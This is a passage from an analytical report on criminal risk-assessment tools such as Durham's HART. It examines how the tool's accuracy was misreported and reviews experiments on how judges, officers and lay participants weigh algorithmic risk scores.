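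### Where "98 percent accurate" came from

HART's low-risk forecasts came true 78.6 percent of the time and its high-risk forecasts 33.8 percent of the time. In May 2017, the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported their accuracy as 98 percent for "low" and 88 percent for "high".

Both numbers appear in Urwin's results, but they measure how often the opposite extreme did not follow a forecast. Of the "low" forecasts, 0.73 out of 30.55, or 2.4 percent, were followed by a serious offence. The other 97.6 percent is the published "98 percent". Of the "high" forecasts, 2.23 out of 18.49, or 12.1 percent, were followed by no offence of any kind. The remaining 87.9 percent count as accurate, and they include any suspect who was later arrested only for a lesser offence such as shoplifting.

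It is also an easy measure to do well on. The next table shows what a tool would score if it gave everybody the same label.

| Label | Forecast came true | If everyone got this label | Forecast avoided the opposite extreme | If everyone got this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 33.8% | 11.9% | 87.9% | 60.2% |
| Low | 78.6% | 39.8% | 97.6% | 88.1% |

A tool that labelled every suspect in Durham "low risk" would have been 88 percent accurate by the measure that put HART at 98 percent. HART's improvement on that is useful, since 2.4 percent of the people it labelled low risk committed serious offences, compared with 11.9 percent of all suspects. But readers of the news story could not have known that the baseline was 88 percent.

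The people closest to the project encouraged the misreading. Urwin's thesis concludes that the force can be 98 percent sure the worst error will not occur, which is true only of suspects labelled low risk. The University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* says more carefully that the system is 98 percent accurate at avoiding the most dangerous error, and gives the overall accuracy as about 63 percent. But it also defines "high risk" as "highly likely to commit a new serious offence". An officer who relied on that definition would have put the risk far above 34 percent.

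### Close votes and clear ones

Urwin reports how the 509 trees voted in nine cases. In one, 248 trees voted high, 242 moderate and 19 low. In another, 414 voted high, 87 moderate and 8 low. Both suspects received the label "high risk". If four trees had switched from high to moderate in the first case, that suspect would have been labelled "moderate" and been eligible for Checkpoint.

Because there are three labels, a suspect can be labelled "high" with less than half the votes. The 248 votes were 49 percent of the total, and another suspect was labelled high with 228, or 45 percent.

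These nine cases are too few to show how risk rises with the number of votes for "high". The suspects with 414 and 228 votes went on to commit serious offences, while those with 308 and 248 had no new arrest. But Durham had thousands of cases, and it could have grouped the 2013 suspects by number of votes, calculated the rate of serious offences in each group, and given officers that rate along with the label. The rates would have shown officers any difference in risk between a narrow "high" and a clear one.

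### How far a "high" label should move an officer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much weight the label deserves. It is easiest to use with odds, p / (1 − p):

odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how often the label appears among people who go on to a serious offence with how often it appears among people who don't. In Urwin's table, HART gave a "high" label to 6.26 of the 11.86 percent with a serious offence, which is 52.8 percent of them. It gave the same label to 12.24 of the 88.14 percent without one, or 13.9 percent. The ratio is

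0.528 / 0.139 = 3.8

If all we know about a suspect is that Durham police have arrested him, we should start from the base rate of 11.9 percent, which is odds of 0.135. Multiplying those odds by 3.8 gives 0.51, or a probability of 34 percent, the same figure as in the first row of the table.

The same calculation for the other labels shows that HART was better at identifying people who would not commit a serious offence than people who would. A "low" label multiplies the odds of a serious offence by 0.18, which lowers the probability from 11.9 percent to 2.4 percent. A "moderate" label multiplies the odds by 0.79, which lowers the probability only to 9.6 percent, so it is almost uninformative about serious offending.

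Custody officers, however, have the suspect's record in front of them, so they don't start from the base rate. HART's label is largely a summary of that record. In the 2013 data, suspects labelled high had an average of 32 earlier offences, compared with less than one for those labelled low. Suspects labelled high had first offended at 17 or 18, compared with about age 32 for those labelled low who had a record.

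Suppose an officer reads a long record and correctly puts the risk of a serious offence at 34 percent. HART then produces a "high" label from the same record. The label adds nothing, so the officer should stay at 34. If the officer instead treats it as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by 3.8 again, the result is

0.51 × 3.8 = 1.94

which is a probability of 66 percent. The suspect has gone from "probably won't" to "probably will" although nobody has learned anything new about him. Officers are unlikely to do this sum, but the same thing happens informally when one of them thinks "he has a terrible record, and the computer says he's high risk too".

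The correct multiplier depends on what the officer already knows. It is

Pr("high" | serious offence, officer's information) / Pr("high" | no serious offence, officer's information)

If the label can be worked out entirely from facts the officer has already weighed correctly, both probabilities are the same and the ratio is 1. If the officer has seen nothing relevant, the ratio is 3.8. Most real cases probably fall in between, but Urwin's table does not record what the officers knew, so we cannot tell from it where they fall.

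An officer who has read the file should still consider the label, because people often weigh a record badly. An officer who looks at the same long record and estimates the risk at 10 percent has probably underestimated it, and ought to move up towards 34 percent. The label then corrects the officer's reading of the evidence. It is a mistake to treat the label as further evidence when that reading was already sound.

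A safer method is to start with the 34 percent and adjust it only for facts the tool did not have. HART used Durham's own records, so its scores did not reflect offences elsewhere in the country. In five of the nine cases that Urwin examined, the national police computer held warnings, for example about violence or mental health. If such a warning were twice as common among "high" suspects who went on to commit a serious offence as among those who did not (an invented figure), it would double the odds from 0.51 to 1.02 and justify raising the probability to about 51 percent.

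Kent and colleagues give similar advice about overrides. They want officers to see which factors a tool has used, so that officers don't override it because of a factor already included in its output, and to override it only for circumstances it does not capture. An officer using HART could easily have checked its list of 34 predictors, but it would have been harder to find out how much each had mattered in a given case, because the model contained more than 4.2 million decision points.

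### HART against the custody officers

From September 2016, Durham police asked custody officers to make their own forecasts. For each suspect, officers predicted whether the person would be arrested again in the Durham area within two years, and whether any of the new offences would be serious. Their answers translate directly into HART's three labels. HART also produced a forecast for each of these suspects, but the force hid it from the officers.

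Urwin compared 888 pairs of forecasts from the first seven weeks and found that they agreed in 56 percent of cases. Both sets of forecasts rated more than half of the suspects "moderate", so many would have matched by chance. If each set's labels had been assigned at random in the same proportions, about 45 percent of the pairs would have agreed.

HART and the officers differed most over which suspects were high risk. HART labelled 134 suspects high and the officers labelled 57 high, but only 14 suspects were on both lists. HART rated 12 of the officers' 57 as low. Urwin suspects that officers preferred "moderate" because a mistake at either extreme has worse consequences. Her sample left out juveniles, and officers completed only about 80 percent of the forecasts they were supposed to make, so they may have skipped some kinds of suspect more than others.

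Agreement between HART and the officers doesn't show who was right, and the researchers had to wait two years to find out. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022), an article in a police trade magazine, reports Barnes's preliminary results for people taken into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right in 53.8 percent of cases and the officers in 52.2 percent. Distinguishing that 1.6-point gap from luck would take several thousand cases. HART's advantage was larger for "low" forecasts, of which 78.8 percent came true, compared with 66.5 percent for the officers.

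Thompson also writes that HART had labelled as high risk 89.8 percent of those who returned to custody for a serious offence, against 81.2 percent for the officers. This is hard to believe, because HART had given that label to only 53 percent of such people in 2013 and the officers hardly ever used it. The figure looks more like the earlier "88 percent", and may also count every forecast that was not at the opposite extreme from the outcome.

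Fair Trials called HART's 53.8 percent accuracy no better than flipping a coin. That is unfair to HART, because random guessing among its three labels would be right only a third of the time. Always predicting "moderate" is a better baseline. If outcomes were distributed as they had been in 2013, that rule would have been right about 48 percent of the time, roughly five points below HART and four below the officers.

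HART and the officers were nearly equally accurate but disagreed in 44 percent of cases, so they were probably making different mistakes. An officer who could tell when to trust HART might therefore have been more accurate than either HART or officers alone, but an officer who always followed it would have gained very little.

The exercise does not show how much officers relied on HART, because they never saw its forecasts. Officers and HART disagreed in 389 cases in Urwin's sample, but the officers had no chance to switch to HART's answer. To measure reliance, the force would have had to record the officer's forecast, reveal the label, and then record the final decision. Urwin acknowledged that nobody knew yet how officers would react, and thought they might use the label when it confirmed their views and disregard it otherwise. Lawrence Sherman, another Cambridge criminologist involved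 in the project, told the BBC in 2017 that the next step was a randomised experiment in which officers would see HART's output in some cases and not in others. Five years later, Thompson's reported results were still a comparison of separate forecasts.

Durham stopped using HART in 2021, according to Kent and colleagues and Fair Trials, though Thompson gives the date as September 2020. The force cited the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model so that it met ethical and legal requirements, and did not blame the model's accuracy. The model did need refreshing, since the accuracy of the version built on data from 2008 to 2012 fell from an estimated 68.5 percent to 62.8 percent on arrests from 2013 and 53.8 percent on those from 2016 and 2017. Ageing may not explain the whole decline, because the 2016 and 2017 cases also differed in other ways.

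By then HART had assessed about 12,200 people, many of them more than once, and had issued 3,292 "high" labels, according to figures that Fair Trials obtained under freedom of information law. If the 2013 rate still held, about 2,200 of those labels wrongly predicted a serious offence. Durham has not released how many of the people it assessed went to Checkpoint and how many it prosecuted, so the effect of the labels on their cases is unknown.

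### How other tools compare

HART's "high" label was weak even though the tool ranked people about as well as almost any in the field. Its AUC for serious offences, calculated from the three labels in Urwin's table, is about 0.75. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) covers 36 validation studies with almost 600,000 participants. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 participants and no tool developers among their authors, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The LSI-R, a widely used questionnaire on criminal history and personal circumstances, averaged 0.64 across six of these studies. Tools that structure an assessor's judgement did no better or worse than those that calculate a score.

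Even these figures may be unreliable. Fazel and colleagues judged 14 of the 16 studies to be at high risk of bias. Many American studies used only one state's records, for example, so someone who moved away and offended elsewhere was recorded as not reoffending. Smaller studies and those with a developer among the authors tended to report higher AUCs.

An AUC also doesn't show whether 30 or 70 percent of a tool's "high" group reoffend, as Fazel and colleagues point out, and only two of their 36 studies reported calibration. Both examined Static-99, a checklist for men convicted of sexual offences. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, so a stated risk of 19 percent would have meant an actual risk of about 10 percent. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but the margin of error included perfect calibration.

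Better reporting is possible. OxRec, a risk tool used on people leaving prison, has a published formula, and *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment for People in the Criminal Justice System* reports that OxRec's developers tested both its ranking and its calibration, in Sweden and again in the Netherlands. Seena Fazel, who led the review of sentencing tools, is one of those developers, so OxRec too would benefit from a test by researchers who did not develop it.

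## Experiments on how much weight people give a score

Unlike the Durham comparison, experiments can show how seeing a score changes people's minds, because the researcher decides who sees it and when. The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, computer advice changed fewer than 8 percent of people's predictions, while in another, people gave a risk score more weight than their own judgement. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers measured influence.

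### Automation bias in a simulated cockpit

The idea of automation bias comes largely from research on flying. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to do a simulated flight task while watching gauges. Some also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The gauges were always accurate, but the aid occasionally failed.

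When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had the aid missed the event more often than students who had only the gauges. Psychologists call such a miss an omission error. Students also made commission errors, which means they followed wrong instructions from the aid even though the gauges contradicted them.

A judge could make either error with a risk score. She would make an omission error if a low score led her to overlook a danger that the checklist does not measure, such as a first-degree violent charge against someone with no record. She would make a commission error if she relied on a high score after learning that the clerk had entered the wrong birth date. But while the students could see at once from a gauge that the aid was wrong, nothing in Daniel's file can show that 45 percent is wrong for him. Researchers studying risk scores have therefore mostly measured how far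 people move towards the score and whether doing so makes them more accurate.

### How far people move towards a score

For *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) used an online research platform to recruit 103 Americans who had reported serving on a jury. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. After each prediction, they saw a computer program's answer, "will" or "will not", with a reminder that the program was right about 68 percent of defendants. They could then change their answer.

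Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 percent. This figure understates the advice's influence, because participants had already agreed with the program in 3,692 cases and had no reason to change. They switched to the program's answer in 340 of the other 1,458 cases, so reliance, in Guo and colleagues' sense of switching after an initial disagreement, was 23 percent.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also concluded that the advice had more effect when the program predicted no new crime, since 260 of the 390 changes went in that direction. But participants' initial predictions were much harsher than the program's, so far more predictions could change in that direction.

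| Program's prediction | Participants who disagreed before seeing it | Participants who disagreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| New crime | 309 | 229 |
| No new crime | 1,149 | 939 |

Disagreement fell by 26 percent where the program predicted a new crime and by 18 percent where it predicted none. People who disagreed with the program were therefore, if anything, more likely to be persuaded when it predicted a new crime.

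Participants' accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 percent, so most of them would have done better to follow the program more often. Telling a new group the true outcome after every case did not make them follow the program more, and neither did paying people for correct answers. People did follow it more when they were paid to do so. Each of these variations had only 20 participants, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate effect.

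People moved much further in an experiment that asked for percentages. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) gave each of 554 online participants descriptions of 25 felony defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested again before trial. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw the estimate of a statistical model that ranked defendants about as well as the tools courts use (AUC 0.67). Green and Chen scored the estimates with a version of the Brier score in which higher is better. The table converts their results to the usual version, in which lower is better.

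| | People without the score | People with the score | The score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.244 | 0.214 | 0.193 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The score's influence, calculated as a weight of advice by comparing the two groups, averaged 0.61. That is large, but giving the score more weight would have made predictions more accurate. Only 24 percent of the participants who saw the score did better than it. Of the 156 people who described their method, the ten who said they had followed the score completely had the best results. Participants who were more confident in their predictions tended to be less accurate. Participants' opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their cases.

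However, the design favoured the model. Apart from race and gender, participants knew only the five facts that the model used, so they could hardly improve on its answer. A judge who has just learned that a gang is threatening the defendant has relevant information that the model does not use, so a weight of 0.61 on the model's answer could be too high for her.

A study that counts only changed yes-or-no answers will miss much of a score's influence, which may help explain the difference between 23 percent and 0.61. A person who lowers an estimate from 80 to 60 percent after seeing a score of 40 has moved halfway to the score, but will probably still answer "yes" if asked whether the defendant will be arrested. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis*, asked for both kinds of answer. Their 531 online participants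 assessed people sentenced in Pennsylvania, and about half answered both before and after seeing a model's estimate. On average, this group's percentage estimates moved 37 percent of the way to the model's. Yet they changed only 10 percent of their yes-or-no predictions, and agreement with the model rose from 61.7 to 65.4 percent.

Researchers have drawn different lessons from these experiments. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for a person to check or control what an algorithm recommends. He argues that most research shows people cannot do this reliably. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find only modest effects of advice in the laboratory, and no sign in the wider evidence that judges rely too much on the tools. Both conclusions can be right, because participants who cannot tell when a score is wrong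 supervise it poorly even if they usually trust their own judgment too much.

### From a percentage to "he will"

Fogliato and colleagues also found direct evidence of people confusing a risk forecast with an individual prediction. Participants estimated each person's chance of being arrested again within three years, then said whether they thought a new arrest had happened. The researchers paid them for accuracy on both questions, so participants could expect to earn the most by answering "yes" only when their own estimate was at least 50 percent.

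Only about a third of participants followed that rule. When the estimate was below 50 percent, participants still predicted a new arrest 26 percent of the time. For estimates between 40 and 49 percent, a range that includes Daniel's 45 percent, they predicted one 44 percent of the time. Overall, they predicted new arrests for 59 percent of the people they assessed, but only 42 percent were arrested again.

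Participants who had not seen the model's estimates did much the same, so the model did not cause this. People made the mistake when they turned their own percentages into a yes or no. Despite the payments, some may have taken the second question to mean "is this person worth worrying about?" An official who reads a risk score that way could treat "45 percent" as "he will" without placing too much trust in the tool.

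### Race, stereotypes and selective adherence

People may also give the same score different weight depending on the defendant's race. Green and Chen compared how participants in the 2019 experiment used the model for Black and white defendants. When the model's estimate was lower than the one people made unaided, it had almost the same influence for both groups (0.61 and 0.60). When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants.

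The effect on the estimates was small. When the model's figure was higher, it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants. The 1.2-point gap was not statistically significant when the researchers compared defendants' averages, but it was when they treated each prediction separately.

Participants also raised the model's figure more often for Black defendants (30 percent of the time) than for white defendants (22 percent). Race had no significant effect on these adjustments once the researchers controlled for age, charge and criminal record. Participants were adding risk for earlier arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants. This double counting, which could also raise a Durham officer's estimate from 34 to 66 percent, therefore affected Black defendants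 more.

Fogliato and colleagues looked for these racial differences but did not find them. They used another state's records, and their model included race as a predictor to avoid overestimating white offenders' risk relative to that of Black offenders. It is therefore unclear whether the earlier result was due to chance or depends on the tool and the cases.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested Dutch participants for a related bias, which they call "selective adherence": following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants made a personnel decision about schoolteachers, using a prediction of how well each teacher would perform. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that an equivalent one came from human experts. Other evidence about the teachers gave participants a reason to doubt the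 prediction.

In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human experts. The second, with 904 participants, produced the same result. It also varied whether the unfavourable prediction concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped group. Participants followed the advice more often when it matched the stereotype, and this effect was similar whether the advice came from the algorithm or the experts.

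The third experiment is the most relevant to government because its 1,345 participants were civil servants. They too gave the algorithm no special deference, but they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a scandal had made them wary. Shortly before the experiment, the public had learned that the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. Civil servants might have behaved differently from the earlier participants even without a scandal, and people who had just read about discrimination might have taken care not to appear biased in a survey.

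These experiments tested a narrower claim than the cockpit study did, though they are sometimes cited as evidence against automation bias. Skitka and colleagues compared people who had an aid with people who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of the same advice. Their participants could have given both sources too much weight, and the comparison would still have shown no difference. The results do suggest that replacing the algorithm with a human expert would not have removed the stereotype's influence.

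### Aversion and appreciation

Other experiments have found that people avoid algorithms that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They forgave a human forecaster's errors more easily.

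In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite. Participants made a numerical estimate, such as how high a song would rise in the charts, and could revise it after receiving advice. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

One difference between the two studies is that Dietvorst and colleagues' participants turned against the model after seeing it make errors, while Logg and colleagues' participants had seen no errors. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, the preference for the algorithm weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, rather than between its estimate and another person's. Professionals who made forecasts for a living also gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

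An experienced judge meets all three conditions that favour aversion. She has expertise, her alternative to the score is her own judgement, and she will eventually hear about someone who scored low and committed a serious crime after release. But she cannot know which of the people she jailed on a high score would have stayed out of trouble. If aversion depends on visible errors, judges should lose trust in low scores faster than in high ones.

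People can also adjust their trust sensibly, at least when the task makes it possible. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had more than 400 online participants play a game in which they drilled for oil on three maps, with a computer suggesting where to drill. Players relied more on the suggestions when the researchers had made the system more accurate, and showed neither aversion nor automation bias. They saw how much oil they had found after each of their 25 clicks on each map, whereas real officials learn the outcome months later, if at all. Immediate feedback did not lead Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants to adjust their trust in this way, perhaps because they saw only whether a yes-or-no prediction had come true.

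### Anchoring, objectivity and haste

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to a number one has just seen. It can affect professionals even when the number is meaningless. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), legal professionals threw loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number gave eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low one. An official who sees a risk score before reading the file might likewise start from the score and adjust too little.

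Fogliato and colleagues tested whether anchoring gives the score more influence by randomly varying when people saw the model's estimate. One group saw it alongside the description of the offender. The other group answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers. If anchoring had this effect, the answers of the group that saw the estimate from the start should have been closer to it.

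| Group | Average distance from the model's estimate |
|---|---|
| Saw the estimate from the start | 16.1 points |
| Answered first: before seeing the estimate | 18.8 points |
| Answered first: after revising | 13.3 points |

Instead, people who had committed to an answer before seeing the score ended up closer to the model, possibly because a second chance to answer prompted them to revise. The two groups were equally accurate. By contrast, Fogliato and colleagues report that in Green and Chen's separate experiments, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), participants made better predictions if they had answered before seeing the score.

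Fogliato and colleagues describe their result as an absence of anchoring, which is true only in a limited sense. People who saw the algorithm's estimate from the start were still closer to it (16.1 points away) than people who had not yet seen it (18.8 points). The result counts against the idea that a score influences people more when they see it first, but it does not rule out the more serious worry that a wrong score would pull their estimates in the wrong direction. It is usually sensible to move towards an informative score but never towards a dice roll, and only an experiment with false or arbitrary scores can distinguish the two responses.

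Another proposed cause is that people see algorithms as objective. Researchers can test this directly by giving everyone the same advice and changing only its stated source. Logg and colleagues' participants gave more weight to advice attributed to an algorithm, which supports the idea. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch participants treated the sources alike in all three experiments. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice described as statistical had substantially less effect than advice described as human. Apparent objectivity may matter in some tasks, but it does not reliably make people defer to a risk score.

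There is less evidence on time pressure. Busy officials might accept a score because checking it takes too long, and this could matter a great deal in courts that decide bail in a few minutes. Participants in the study by Fogliato and colleagues took a median of ten seconds per assessment. More than a third of their yes-or-no predictions differed from the model's, so they were not simply copying it. Excluding the fastest answers did not reveal any anchoring either. But participants chose their own pace, so those who rushed may have differed from the others in many ways. A proper test would impose a deadline on randomly chosen participants.

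### Caring more about risk

A score could also change an official's decision without changing her beliefs about the defendant. Under the rule from the discussion of when to act, she should detain someone only if the probability p is greater than C / H, the burden of detention divided by the harm it would avoid. Trusting the score too much distorts her estimate of p. But seeing a score on every file might also make her think more about crime and less about liberty, which would lower C / H. She could then estimate p correctly and still detain more people than before.

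Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to separate these effects. They recruited 2,140 online participants. About half dealt with defendants awaiting trial, and the rest dealt with applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, some people saw a model's risk estimate and others did not. Three-quarters made decisions (detain or release, reject or approve), and the rest estimated the risk as a percentage. The researchers did not ask anyone to do both, because asking for a percentage would have drawn attention to risk. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant to infer how risky the deciders had believed that person to be.

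For the pretrial cases they fitted a curve of this form, where d is the chance of detention and r is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points:

ln(d / (1 − d)) = a + b × r

Without the score, a was −2.74 and b was 0.60. With it, they were −3.88 and 0.87. Each extra ten points of perceived risk therefore multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Showing the score lowered the chance of detention by about 6 points at a perceived risk of 30 percent and raised it by about 9 points at 60 percent. The two curves cross at about 42 percent, so showing the score would have barely changed Daniel's chance of detention.

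In the researchers' simulations, the greater weight participants gave to risk reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. The gap in detention rates between the two groups grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points because Black defendants had higher perceived risks on average.

In the loan decisions, the model's estimates lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. Simulations suggest that the rejection rate would have fallen from about 22 to 15 percent if people had weighed risk as before, but the actual rate was about 23 percent. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent had an 8.7 percent chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8 percent chance with it. Participants did not seem to notice that they were giving risk more weight, and those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions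 on risk.

This interpretation depends on the assumption that the deciders believed what the estimators believed. People asked to give a percentage after seeing the model's may well have moved towards it more than people asked only to approve or reject a loan. In that case, some deciders rejected applicants because they still thought them risky, not because they had become more cautious. Green and Chen report that their data rule out some alternative explanations, such as participants becoming more confident in their estimates. But they did not measure the deciders' own beliefs, and could not have done so without affecting the behaviour they wanted to study.

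Green and Chen also describe an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) in which 340 judges chose sentences for invented cases. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to incarcerate a poor defendant and less likely to incarcerate a better-off one. Green and Chen point out that the judges may have given risk more weight, or may only have changed their minds about how risky each defendant was. Either way, the experiment shows that a score can change professionals' decisions, at least in invented cases.

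### What vignettes and online volunteers leave out

Few of these experiments involved officials. When Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the field in 2026, the laboratory evidence they cited on advice about reoffending still came from the two 2019 experiments with lay people. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that using lay people makes it easier to isolate the effect of the advice, because judges bring different habits and experience of the tools. Green and Chen add that judges show many of the same biases as everyone else. Fogliato and colleagues expect judges' risk estimates to be very similar to those of their own participants.

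Online volunteers are an unusual group, though. About 900 of the 1,438 people who started Fogliato and colleagues' survey failed a check that they were reading the descriptions. Four-fifths of those who remained had college degrees. They had only a few dollars at stake, and they would never meet the person they were assessing or have to defend their decision to a victim or a newspaper.

The descriptions also leave out most of what a judge sees. A vignette contains a few relevant facts, whereas a real file may include police reports and victims' statements that mix useful details with misleading ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that this makes people in experiments look better at forecasting than they would be in court. It may also make the score look less useful than it would be to someone struggling with a messy file. But a vignette gives people no chance to spot the rare fact that would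 justify overruling the score.

Most importantly, predicting an arrest is a different task from deciding what to do about someone. Fogliato and colleagues compared their participants' predictions with the sentences that Pennsylvania judges had passed. Among people convicted of drug offences, judges incarcerated 68 percent of those charged with felonies and 21 percent of those charged with misdemeanors. The two groups were rearrested at almost the same rate, 47 and 45 percent. The judges were evidently punishing the more serious offence, so a score that changed their estimate of the risk might have made little difference to the sentence.

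## Experiments on wording, display and procedure

An agency has little control over how a judge reasons, but it can choose how to present a risk score and when. It can report Daniel's result as "moderate", as 45 percent or as 45 out of 100, either before or after the judge reads the file. If officials give scores too much weight because they mistake a forecast for a statement about one person, plainer wording should help. Researchers have tested this with clinicians, mock jurors and court staff, and wording mattered in some settings but made no detectable difference in others.

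### "20 percent" or "20 out of 100"

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor ran the best-known experiments, published in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000). They surveyed forensic psychologists and psychiatrists about patients hospitalized with mental disorders. One questionnaire went to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied.

*Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment in which clinicians read another expert's estimate of the risk that a patient would be violent after discharge. When the estimate was that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41 percent of clinicians would have refused to discharge him, compared with 21 percent when the estimate was that similar patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so.

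The two estimates are the same and call for the same decision, so the wording alone changed the answer of about one clinician in five. The experiment can't show whether the frequency made clinicians too cautious or the percentage made them too relaxed.

Slovic and colleagues attribute the gap to what people picture. In follow-up studies, a 10 or 20 percent chance brought to mind one person who would probably hurt nobody, while frequencies such as 20 in 100 brought to mind the violent patients. One participant imagined "some guy going crazy and killing someone". People seem to overlook the total number of patients when they picture the violent ones. In a related experiment by Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994), people who could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean often preferred a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10. They knew the odds were worse, but felt they had a better chance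 with more red beans.

Clearer wording may not stop officials from over-reading a score. "20 out of every 100 similar patients" is about as plain as a risk forecast can be, but it made clinicians more likely to detain the patient.

Slovic and colleagues found that the answer scale also affected clinicians' own estimates. Clinicians judged violence less likely when the scale offered more small probabilities. Teaching them how to make such judgements did not remove the effect.

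Court staff reacted differently in a later experiment. In *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues asked 246 people who work on pretrial cases whether they would recommend releasing someone with or without conditions. The researchers varied the person's race, the level of risk, the format (a percentage or a frequency) and the framing (the chance of success or of failure). Neither format nor framing changed the recommendations. If half the participants saw each format, the experiment would probably have detected a gap as large as 41 versus 21 percent, but it could have missed a gap of five or ten points.

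The task may explain the difference. A missed court date is less frightening to picture than a violent patient, and these participants were choosing between two kinds of release. They were also more likely to recommend conditions at high risk than at low risk when the person was white, but not when the person was Black. Reformatting the score couldn't do much in the cases where the person was Black, because the risk level made no difference to the recommendation.

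### What people hear in "high risk"

Labels have a clearer effect, at least on jurors. In some American states, a jury can have a man confined indefinitely after he finishes his sentence for a sexual offence if he is likely to offend again. Krauss, Cook and Klapatch (2018), in *Risk assessment communication difficulties*, simulated such a hearing. They gave mock jurors a result from the Static-99R, a revised version of Static-99, at one of four risk levels, as either a verbal label or a number. Higher risk levels led to more decisions to confine the man only among jurors who received labels. Those jurors treated the four levels as two, "low" and "high".

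The article *‘He seems odd’* (2021) reports a similar experiment and describes an earlier one by Varela and colleagues (2014) that shows the label's effect more directly. Some of their 211 prospective jurors read that a man with a score of 6 was "high risk". Others read that police had rearrested 31.2 percent of men with that score for a sexual offence within five years. Those who saw the label rated his risk considerably higher. For a man with a low score, the format made no such difference. According to Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, people who read about the low score tended to call the results unimportant and hard to understand.

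Jurors' expectations about reoffending may explain this. In one survey, members of the public guessed on average that 74 percent of people convicted of a sexual offence would commit another, while studies find rates of 5 to 15 percent. Someone who expects 74 percent will find "31.2 percent" reassuring, but will take "high risk" as confirming what he already thought.

Giving weight to a numerical estimate can also reduce the influence of worse evidence. In *‘He seems odd’*, 427 online mock jurors estimated a man's risk before and after seeing his result on the Static-99R, a risk assessment tool. Some read that he had been a bank manager and played the organ at church, while others read that he was a janitor whom a neighbour found odd. Jurors who read the unflattering description initially gave higher estimates, although none of these details has a proven link to reoffending. The difference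 between the groups was no longer significant after they saw the result.

McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, tested how judges and probation staff interpret risk labels. They gave 309 participants, mostly probation officers, a description of a 15-year-old arrested for the first time, for simple assault. Each description included one of four risk labels, and participants estimated the chance that he would commit another crime within a year.

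| Label | Average estimate | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 0% | 50% |
| Moderate | 37% | 5% | 80% |
| High | 51% | 0% | 81% |
| Very high | 55% | 30% | 91% |

On average the labels conveyed the right order, but one participant's "low" could mean a higher risk than another's "very high". The researchers excluded another 123 people from the analysis because they gave the wrong risk level, or none, in a check on whether they had read the description. A court cannot exclude staff who make the same mistake. Of the remaining participants, 33 said that reports from their local tool gave a percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of them worked in states whose tools had no such figures.

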